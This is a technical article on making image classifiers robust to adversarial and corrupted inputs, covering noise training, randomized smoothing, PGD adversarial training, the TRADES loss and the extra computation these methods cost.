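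One part of the argument does not assume linearity. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, for any classifier with an error rate of μ < ½ on the noisy copies, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A model can therefore keep errors far from noisy images only if it makes very few errors in noise. But the inequality gives only an upper bound on the distance, so a low error rate in noise does not guarantee that errors are far away.

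Even under the linear formula, robustness at standard budgets requires error rates far below what noise training achieves. For the nearest error to be at least 0.5 from an image, the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, a model can misclassify only about three in ten million noisy copies of that image at σ = 0.1. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a network at that noise level, and about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. By the formula, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

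The L-infinity budget of 8/255 is even more demanding. For a linear model whose weights point in a random direction, an attacker with this budget can shift the score as much as an L2 change of about 1.38 would. Withstanding this attack requires an error rate of about two in a hundred million under noise with σ = 0.25. A network trained at that noise level correctly classified 99.4% of noisy training images but only 62.2% of noisy test images. More training on the same images would hardly help, since the network already fits them almost perfectly.

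A network can make fewer errors on adversarial inputs and still make more errors on randomly corrupted ones. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network that Mądry's group had released. It resisted small L-infinity changes, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When random pixels were set to black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. This is probably because it had learned to apply a threshold to the nearly black-and-white pixels, which removes small changes but does not help with larger ones.

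Measuring accuracy in noise is still an easy way to spot defences that may not work. Ford and colleagues examined several published ImageNet defences that stronger attacks had already defeated, including JPEG compression and coarser pixel values, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence for photographs that doesn't improve accuracy in noise deserves suspicion, although the MNIST network shows that this test could also reject a defence that works.

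### Adding noise at prediction time

Noise training can provide a guarantee if the model also uses noise when it makes predictions. This method is called randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius that it can guarantee from the class probabilities alone. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. This is ordinary augmentation, with no search for worst-case changes.
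2. To classify an image, make many noisy copies with the same σ, run each through the network and count the predicted classes.
3. Return the most common class, or abstain if its lead could be due to chance.
4. To certify the prediction, draw a much larger sample of copies and use it to calculate p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to that class. If p is above ½, the certified L2 radius is

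$$R\;=\;\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

No change with an L2 norm below R can alter the class that would win a vote over all possible noisy copies. The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced the observed votes. When an attacker shifts the image by δ, every noisy copy shifts by δ too. Among all classifiers that assign a share p of the original noisy copies to the top class, the one whose share falls most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The top class's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖₂ < R.

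With μ = 1 − p, this radius equals the distance in Ford and colleagues' formula. For a single deep network, that distance is only an estimate, because a small pocket of errors may lie closer. For the smoothed classifier, it is a guarantee, because too few of the noisy copies fall in such a pocket to change the vote.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and the network labels 98,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat". At 99.9% confidence, the probability of that label is at least about 0.9786. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9786) is about 2.03, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.03 ≈ 0.51, slightly more than the standard L2 budget of 0.5.

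That certificate takes 100,100 forward passes, of which 100 are used to guess the winning class and 100,000 to estimate its probability. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. Predictions without a certificate are much faster. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier was right on 65% of photographs and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was right on 69% and abstained on 1%.

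Randomized smoothing thus moves the extra computation from training to prediction. Training for 200 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images means processing 10 million images. At 100 copies per prediction, the smoothed classifier processes as many after 100,000 predictions, though without backward passes. This may suit a model that makes few, important decisions, but it is a lot of computation for one that classifies images all day.

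The guarantee also costs accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each smoothed classifier got right with at least a given certified radius:

| Noise σ | No radius required | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

More noise gives larger radii but hides more of the image. The zeros come from the sample size, because even if all 100,000 noisy copies agree, they can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Apart from a failure probability of at most 0.1% per certificate, the figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy, so a better attack cannot reduce them. They are not comparable with accuracy under a stated attack, because that is an upper bound.

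The radius formula doesn't contain the number of inputs d, but a classifier can tolerate more noise on larger images. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise. Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the noise and twice the certified radius. The radius can therefore grow in proportion to √d.

Under an L-infinity limit this brings no advantage, because the L2 length of the largest allowed change, ε√d, grows just as fast. A certificate that covers every change of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 needs an L2 radius of 1.74, and even at 1.5 the best classifier in the table had a certified accuracy of only 14%. For changes of up to 4/255 on 224 × 224 ImageNet photographs, the radius would have to be about 6.1, and the best certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%. Randomized smoothing with Gaussian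 noise is thus mainly a defence against small L2 changes. NIST's 2025 guide still lists it beside adversarial training among the defences that have proved resilient.

### Noise, blur and fog

Many models are never attacked but are used on blurred, noisy or foggy images. On such images, noise training and adversarial training have similar strengths and weaknesses, which *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains in terms of image frequency. An image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns make up gradual changes in brightness, and high-frequency patterns make up fine detail. Noise is richer in high frequencies than natural images are, and many kinds of blur change mostly fine detail. Fog and loss of contrast mainly affect low frequencies.

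Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time, always with the same L2 norm, to CIFAR-10 images. An ordinarily trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both greatly reduced the sensitivity to high frequencies but slightly increased it at the lowest ones. Results on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of common image corruptions at five levels of severity, follow the same pattern:

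| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 96% | 68% | 57% | 90% | 82% | 77% |
| With Gaussian noise | 94% | 92% | 80% | 72% | 57% | 83% |
| Adversarial | 87% | 83% | 80% | 73% | 77% | 81% |
| With AutoAugment | 97% | 78% | 76% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

The differences are larger when the corruption is severe. When Ford and colleagues reduced contrast the most, an ordinary network was 86% accurate, an adversarially trained one was 55% accurate, and one trained on Gaussian noise was 19% accurate.

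AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that an automated search chose for their effect on clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes, which resembled the test, and it still gave the best average result. Varied transformations seem to avoid the narrow bias that comes from training on noise alone.

Training on noise with the same frequency content as a corruption doesn't always make a network more robust to that corruption. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise that matched the frequency content of fog. Its accuracy on the most severe fog was 46%, compared with 74% for an ordinary network. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images have more of their content at low frequencies.

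The same experiments show why filtering out fine detail is a poor defence. PGD changes against the ordinary network were spread across all frequencies, and the network was fragile at nearly all of them, so an attacker blocked at high frequencies can search the low ones. After adversarial training, the changes that still fooled the network were concentrated at low frequencies.

### Newer augmentations under attack

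A model that handles fog and blur well may still be vulnerable to an attack. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) tested five newer augmentation methods without adversarial training. MixUp blends two images and their labels, and Manifold MixUp does the same with a network's internal representations. CutOut blanks out part of an image, and CutMix fills the gap with part of another image. The fifth method replaces some training images with ones generated by a diffusion model.

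Earlier studies had reported that some of these methods improve adversarial robustness, but had always combined them with classical augmentation such as flips and crops. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues tested the two separately and together. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and varied the share of augmented images from 10% to 100%. They then ran a 100-step PGD attack with very small budgets of 0.1 in L2 and 1/255 in L-infinity. Networks trained with MixUp, Manifold MixUp or CutMix alone were clearly less robust than networks trained without augmentation. CutOut alone made them slightly less robust, and generated images alone helped slightly on CIFAR-10, the only dataset they were tested on. Classical augmentation improved robustness by a large margin, both alone and combined with the newer methods.

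These gains disappear at the standard budgets. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, every network misclassified about 99.75% or more of the attacked images, regardless of augmentation. At an L2 budget of 0.5, every error rate was about 98% or higher. The choice of augmentation matters only against attacks much weaker than those used in the usual benchmarks. Some of these methods may still help when added to adversarial training.

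Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also compared random and worst-case changes. On CIFAR-10, random changes with an L2 norm of 0.1 altered only about 0.3% to 1% of the networks' predictions, while the PGD attack with the same budget left at least half of the images misclassified. Networks whose predictions changed more often under random changes also tended to be more vulnerable to the attack, which supports the link that Ford and colleagues proposed. But even the networks whose predictions changed least had almost no robust accuracy at the standard budgets.

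### A practical rule

Augmentation is enough when nobody is choosing inputs to exploit the model's errors and the augmentations resemble the input changes that will occur in use. Camera lens wear, sensor noise and bad weather meet the first condition. For these, a varied augmentation policy is better than adversarial training. In the CIFAR-10-C comparison, AutoAugment did five points better than adversarial training on corrupted images and almost ten points better on clean ones.

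The second condition is easy to overestimate. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all but one of the benchmark's corruptions and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy was between 85% and 95% for each of the 13 corruptions they could test this way, but several of the benchmark's corruptions are very similar, such as shot noise and speckle noise. Ford and colleagues found that an ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise was 57% accurate on severely noisy photographs, but only 10% accurate after JPEG compression had altered the noise in ways people can hardly see. A developer should therefore test on corruptions that are absent from training and apply the same compression and resizing to the test images as in real use.

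If someone could profit from causing an error, augmentation alone is not enough. The main exception is a threat limited to small L2 changes, where noise training with a majority vote can work if the lower accuracy and roughly a hundred forward passes per prediction are acceptable. A developer who is unsure whether augmentation has made a model robust enough can run a multi-step attack on a few hundred test images, allowing changes as large as the model needs to withstand. This test takes far less computation than adversarial training, and a robust accuracy near zero shows that augmentation was not enough.

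## Setting up the adversarial training loop

If a test attack shows that augmentation is not enough, a developer can run the same kind of attack inside the training loop, so that each weight update uses the attacked images.

### One training step

The developer starts by choosing a threat model and a budget ε. The budget should be at least as large as the changes the model has to withstand, because protection can fade quickly beyond it. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with ε = 0.3, its accuracy dropped sharply once the attack slightly exceeded that limit.

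FGSM, the simplest search, takes a single gradient-sign step of the full budget:

$$x_{\text{adv}}\;=\;x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. This gives the worst allowed change if the loss is linear across the whole allowed set. If the loss curves, the gradient at the original image may point the wrong way further out. PGD therefore takes K smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

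$$\delta_{t+1}\;=\;\Pi_\Delta\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π_Δ replaces any change outside the allowed set Δ with the nearest one inside it. Under an L-infinity limit, it clips each entry to the range from −ε to ε. Under an L2 limit, it scales any change longer than ε down to length ε. Steps under an L2 limit also usually follow the gradient, rescaled to length α, instead of its signs.

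The whole loop for an L-infinity limit looks like this:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    δ ← random values between −ε and ε, one per pixel value
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        δ ← clip δ to the range [−ε, ε]
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x        (keeps pixel values valid)
    θ ← θ − η · gradient of the mean L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
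```

Here η is the learning rate. The program discards δ after each update because the new weights have different weak points. The loop still includes random augmentation. Mądry and colleagues applied the usual crops and flips to the CIFAR-10 images, then attacked the augmented images.

The random start lets the search reach different parts of the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues used one start per image in each batch, since each image gets a new start on the next pass through the data. They stepped along the signs of the gradient because this makes the step size easier to choose. The gradient can be far smaller for one image than for another, but a sign step always moves each value by α.

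### Two steps by hand

A logistic model with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let the score be z = 4x₁ − 3x₂, and let the probability of class 1 be 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The input is (0.5, 0.5) and its correct label is class 1, so the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The perturbation budget is ε = 0.1 and the step size is α = 0.08.

Suppose the random start is δ = (0.04, 0.06). The first entry raises the score by 0.16 and the second lowers it by 0.18, so they almost cancel. The input gradient there is about (−1.53, 1.15), with signs (−1, +1). A step of 0.08 gives (−0.04, 0.14), and the projection cuts the second entry back to 0.10. The next gradient is about (−1.96, 1.47), which has the same signs. The second step therefore gives (−0.12, 0.18), and the projection cuts this to (−0.10, 0.10).

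| Stage | Change δ | Score | Loss | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered input | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.474 | 62% |
| Random start | (0.04, 0.06) | 0.48 | 0.482 | 62% |
| After one step | (−0.04, 0.10) | 0.04 | 0.673 | 51% |
| After two steps | (−0.10, 0.10) | −0.20 | 0.798 | 45% |

The random change barely affects the loss, while the second gradient step makes the model predict the wrong class. A third step would change nothing, because δ has reached the worst corner of the allowed square. FGSM would have reached the same corner in one step, since the score is linear and the signs of the gradient never change. In a deep network the signs can change from step to step, so PGD recomputes them each time.

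The weight update now uses the altered input (0.4, 0.6). With a learning rate of 1, it changes the weights from (4, −3) to about (4.22, −2.67). The loss at the altered input falls from 0.798 to 0.651, and the prediction there is correct again. The model also becomes less sensitive, because the sum of the absolute weights, which sets how far an attacker can shift the score, falls from 7 to 6.89. The same update on the unaltered input would have left that sum at 7.

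### Danskin's theorem and its limits

The worst change depends on the weights, so it is not obvious that the update may treat δ as a constant. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss over all allowed changes to one image. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1960s optimisation theory, states that if a single change δ* attains this maximum and the loss is smooth in the weights, then

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)\;=\;\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y)$$

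A small change in the weights may also move δ*. But near a maximum, a small allowed move of δ cannot raise the loss to first order, so this movement does not contribute to the weight gradient. The program can therefore find δ*, treat it as a constant and run one ordinary backward pass through the network.

Deep networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. The loss of a ReLU network has kinks where units switch on or off. Mądry and colleagues argue that these points are too rare to matter in practice. A bigger problem is that PGD finds only a local maximum. The theorem still applies if we restrict the attacker to a region where that maximum is the highest point, so the update lowers the loss at the example PGD found, but it may not lower the loss at a worse example elsewhere. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading when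 the search ends far below the true maximum, and notes that practitioners usually stop the search early.

The theorem also gives a weaker result when several changes tie for the maximum, but the gradient at one of them may not give a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) showed this with a counterexample, disproving a conclusion by Mądry and colleagues that any of them would work. Cevher, a co-author, gives a one-line version in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be θδ, with one weight θ and a change δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of 0, so they all tie for the maximum. The gradient at δ = 1 is 1, so the update moves θ below zero, and the worst-case loss rises however small the step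 is.

In that example θ = 0 is already the best value, but the same thing can happen when improvement is possible. Suppose two changes tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of the loss with respect to two weights are (2, 1) for one change and (−1, 1) for the other. A gradient descent step on the first change's loss lowers that loss by 5η but raises the second change's loss by η, so the maximum goes up. Reducing only the second weight would have lowered both losses.

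Exact ties are probably rare, but near-ties have much the same effect unless the learning rate is tiny. Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction, which estimates the best direction from several maximisers instead of one. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster than PGD training early on, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's values using batch statistics. PGD training still worked better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

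Convex optimisation may provide part of the answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) sets out that if the loss is convex in the weights, the gradient at any maximiser is a valid subgradient. A single subgradient step can raise the worst-case loss, but the method still converges if the steps shrink over time. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so this is only an analogy. The main evidence for the loop is empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss on the training images fall steadily throughout training.

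Another objection is that the search maximises cross-entropy, which can lead it to select changes that cause no error. Minimising cross-entropy during training limits the error rate, because cross-entropy is an upper bound on it (up to a constant factor), but maximising an upper bound need not increase the error rate. Suppose one allowed change leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.30 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. The loss is 1.20, but the prediction is still correct. Another change leaves the correct class with 0.40 and gives one wrong class 0.60. The loss is 0.92, but the prediction is wrong. A search that maximises cross-entropy would select the first change, although only the second causes an error.

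Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this mismatch causes weak robustness and robust overfitting, a fall in robust test accuracy late in training. They instead search for the input change that raises some wrong class's score furthest above the correct one's, and use cross-entropy only to update the weights. Cevher's slides show no robust overfitting with a ten-step version. As formulated, the method needs a separate search for each wrong class, or nine per image on CIFAR-10.

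### What the 2017 experiments found

Before 2017, researchers had mostly treated the inner maximisation as intractable and settled for one gradient step. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the result of a longer search depends on its starting point. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, continuing until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range without outliers.

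The searches had found different changes. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the loss dipped along the line between two maxima. The set therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of nearly equal height, which would explain why one random start per batch is enough. It also means the near-ties that cause the problem with Danskin's theorem are common. Cevher's slides report the same pattern.

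From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could still exist, since even 100,000 starting points cover almost none of a 3,072-dimensional space.

They also found that robust classification needs a larger network. A robust classifier has to put the whole box of allowed changes around each image, not just the image itself, on the correct side of the decision boundary, which can require a much more complicated boundary. On MNIST, they started with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks classified digits well after ordinary training, but predicted the same class for every image after PGD training.

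On CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues (2017) trained a ResNet and a version ten times as wide, both with seven attack steps of size 2/255 at ε = 8/255. The wider network raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. This was a large advance at the time over networks with almost no robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% robust accuracy at the same ε under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks.

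### The TRADES loss

The loop so far trains only on altered images, which leaves no direct way to choose between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error rate into two parts. One is the ordinary error rate. The other is the boundary error, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

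$$L_{\text{TRADES}}\;=\;L(\theta,x,y)\;+\;\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here p_θ(x) is the model's list of class probabilities for x. The KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are the same. The first term rewards correct predictions on clean images. The second, with weight β, penalises any allowed change that alters the prediction. Zhang and colleagues write β as 1/λ.

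Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the altered one. The first term is 0.105 and the KL divergence is 0.226. With β = 1 the total is 0.33. With β = 5 the total is 1.24, and the second term makes up more than 90% of it, even though both predictions are correct.

The search also differs slightly in that it looks for the change that most alters the model's own prediction, so the second term can use unlabelled images. At the clean image, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and a search starting there would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore first add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

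They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by another 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 5. On a larger network, a β of 6 gave 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the model from Mądry's group.

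*Auto-ART* (2026), a review and testing tool, cites later work that found the TRADES loss can cause gradient masking under some settings, where misleading gradients weaken the attack and make the model look more robust than it is. Newer losses improve slightly on TRADES. One from *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.3 points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It also raised clean accuracy on both.

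### The usual settings

Bartoldson and colleagues followed a recipe from one of the leading methods on the RobustBench leaderboard. Its main settings for CIFAR-10 are:

| Setting | Value | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 8/255 | Protects against larger changes but lowers clean accuracy |
| Search steps K | 10 | Finds higher losses, with smaller gains from each extra step, and takes more computation |
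| Step size α | 2/255 | Crosses the allowed set faster but searches less finely |
| TRADES weight β | 5 | Trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy |
| Weight-averaging decay | 0.995 | Averages the weights over more past updates |

The number of steps and the step size have to fit the perturbation budget. A pixel value that starts at one end of its allowed range must change by 16/255 to reach the other. Ten steps of 2/255 cover 20/255, which is enough from any starting point. Ten steps of 0.5/255 would cover only 5/255, leaving much of the allowed set out of reach. With steps of 16/255 or more, every step moves each value to one end of its range, so the search only tests corners of the allowed set.

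Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights. After each update, the program multiplies the copy by 0.995 and adds 0.005 times the current weights, so the copy reflects roughly the last 200 updates. The developer tests and uses the averaged copy, which fluctuates less.

The recipe also includes label smoothing of 0.1, which takes a tenth of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. The optimiser is stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that rises and falls over the run. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on images from generative models, because larger datasets improve robustness.

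This basic design has changed little since 2017. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* still generates its training attacks with ten PGD steps and random starts. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component to the network and trains it with existing adversarial methods. For ImageNet, where each step takes far more computation, a common choice is three steps at ε = 4/255.

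### What the loop changes in the model

Adversarial training makes the loss much less sensitive to the input. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compared public ImageNet models on 10,000 unaltered validation images. They measured the L1 norm of the input gradient, which sets the first-order rise in loss under an L-infinity attack. Swin-B and Swin-L are image transformers of different sizes, and the robust accuracy is for AutoAttack at 4/255:

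| Model | Training | Mean gradient norm | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 3,013 | 76.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 57 | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| Swin-B | Standard | 3,892 | 84.8% | 0% |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 37 | 76.9% | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | Standard | 2,408 | 86.1% | 0% |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 34 | 78.5% | 59.6% |

The gradients of the adversarially trained models are 53 to 104 times smaller. This reduction seems to be a cause of robustness, not just a side effect. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B model on clean images and penalised only the gradient norm, its robust accuracy reached 51.6%.

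A small gradient at an image does not prove that the model is robust there. The standard ResNet-50 withstood a ten-step PGD attack on 0.25% of the images, and its average gradient norm on those images was just 0.03. PGD failed because the gradient was too small to guide it, but AutoAttack fooled the model on all of those images.

The loss also becomes flatter, meaning its slope changes less from point to point. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, trained ResNet-18 networks that had finished ordinary training for 10 to 20 more passes on adversarial examples. They estimated the curvature of the loss along different input directions at 100 test images, using the eigenvalues of the Hessian. A few directions had very high curvature before the extra training, and the curvature was much lower afterwards.

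Curvature matters because it lets the loss rise faster than the gradient suggests. Let g be the gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue and c the rise in loss that causes an error. If the loss is close to quadratic, the smallest adversarial change r* satisfies

$$\|r^*\|_2\;\ge\;\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right)$$

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the guaranteed distance is close to 1 when the curvature ν is near zero, 0.5 when ν = 4, and 1/3 when ν = 12.

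Attack results on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 confirm that the loss became more nearly linear, since PGD's additional steps lowered accuracy much less after the extra training. Before it, the network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. Afterwards it was 61.0% and 56.9%. To test whether flatness helps on its own, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. At 8/255 its robust accuracy was 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. Lower curvature therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the benefit.

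The gradients also become easier for people to interpret. Tsipras and colleagues plotted them as images and found that those of standard networks look like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other visible features. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated the size of the gradient at each pixel with the strength of the edges there, both on a logarithmic scale, and found a correlation of −0.44 for a standard Swin-B and +0.57 for an adversarially trained one. The standard model was thus most sensitive in the flat parts of an image, where small changes mean little to a person.

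Attacks on robust models look different from attacks on standard models for the same reason. When Tsipras and colleagues allowed much larger changes than in training, the images altered to fool robust models often looked like members of another class, while those altered to fool standard models still looked like noisy copies of the originals.

In a small network, we can see how adversarial training changes the weights. Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust MNIST model and found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each had a single nonzero weight, so it only rescaled the image and applied a threshold. They then tried building these features into networks by hand instead of using adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting models on every test image.

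## Counting the extra computation

Random augmentation adds almost no computation to a training run, because it changes the pixel values before the image enters the network. Adding noise to a CIFAR-10 image means drawing and adding 3,072 random numbers, while one forward pass of ResNet-18 on that image takes about 1.1 billion floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that researchers count to measure training computation. Augmentation adds much computation only when a developer trains on several copies of every image. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) uses three copies of each batch, one unaltered and two augmented, and each copy needs its own passes through the network.

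An attack adds passes at every step, because every step needs a new gradient.

### The price of a gradient

For a layer with input x and a weight matrix W of m rows and n columns, the forward pass computes Wx, which takes mn multiplications. The backward pass uses g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, to compute both Wᵀg, the gradient passed to the previous layer, and gxᵀ, the gradient for the layer's own weights. Each takes another mn multiplications, so a full backward pass needs about twice the computation of a forward pass. The same ratio holds for convolutional layers.

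An attack doesn't change the weights, so its backward pass computes only Wᵀg at each layer. This takes about as much computation as one forward pass.

One backward pass gives the attacker the slope of the loss along all 3,072 pixel values. Estimating those slopes by nudging one value at a time would take 3,072 extra forward passes.

### Ten steps, counted two ways

The simplest method is to count every forward and backward pass equally. A K-step attack runs K of each, and the weight update adds one more of each. Ordinary training needs only the update, so adversarial training takes K + 1 times as much computation, or 11 times for a ten-step attack. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) count this way in *SORA*, giving 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch for ten-step PGD and two of each for FGSM.

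Weighting the passes by their FLOPs gives a lower figure. With a forward pass as the unit, an attack step costs 2 and the weight update costs 3, so

$$\text{multiplier}\;=\;\frac{2K+3}{3}\;=\;1+\tfrac23K$$

For ten steps this is 23/3, or about 7.7. For FGSM it is 5/3, or about 1.7.

The TRADES loss raises the count because it compares the model's predictions on the clean and altered images. The update then runs forward and backward on both, which costs 6 instead of 3, and the multiplier becomes (20 + 6)/3, or about 8.7. Bartoldson and colleagues put it at 9. The difference is one forward pass:

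| Part of one TRADES iteration | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Clean predictions for the attack to compare against | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, forward | 10 |
| Ten attack steps, backward to the input only | 10 |
| Loss on clean and altered images, forward | 2 |
| Loss on clean and altered images, full backward | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Dividing 27 by 3, the figure for ordinary training, gives a multiplier of 9, and PyTorch's FLOP counter confirmed the 27. Bartoldson and colleagues' code computes the clean predictions twice. They note that a more efficient program could reuse the first set, which would lower the multiplier to 8.7. Counting all passes equally misses most of the computation that TRADES adds to plain PGD. Teymourian and colleagues list TRADES at 12 forward and 11 backward passes, only one pass more than plain PGD, but its last backward pass covers twice as many images.

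The weighted count assumes that the program skips the weight gradients during the attack. If it instead computes them at every step and discards them, each step takes 3 units of computation instead of 2. Plain ten-step PGD then takes (30 + 3)/3 = 11 times as much computation as ordinary training, the same as in the simple count. A developer whose adversarial training takes 11 times as long as ordinary training should check for this first.

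### A budget for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10

Suppose a developer trains ResNet-18 for 100 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which takes 5 million forward passes, each on one image. In the usual CIFAR-10 version, a forward pass needs about 0.56 billion multiplications and as many additions, which gives the 1.1 billion FLOPs above. The 5 million forward passes therefore take about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

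For the hours, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, provide a measured starting point. They trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) with more than twenty methods, and FGSM training took 1,996 seconds. Scaling that time by the weighted count gives the other rows:

| Training | Forward passes per image | Total FLOPs | Hours on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with crops and flips | 3 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 0.33 |
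| With added noise | 3 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 0.33 |
| FGSM | 5 | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 0.55 (measured) |
| Ten-step PGD | 23 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 2.6 |
| Ten-step PGD with TRADES | 27 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 |

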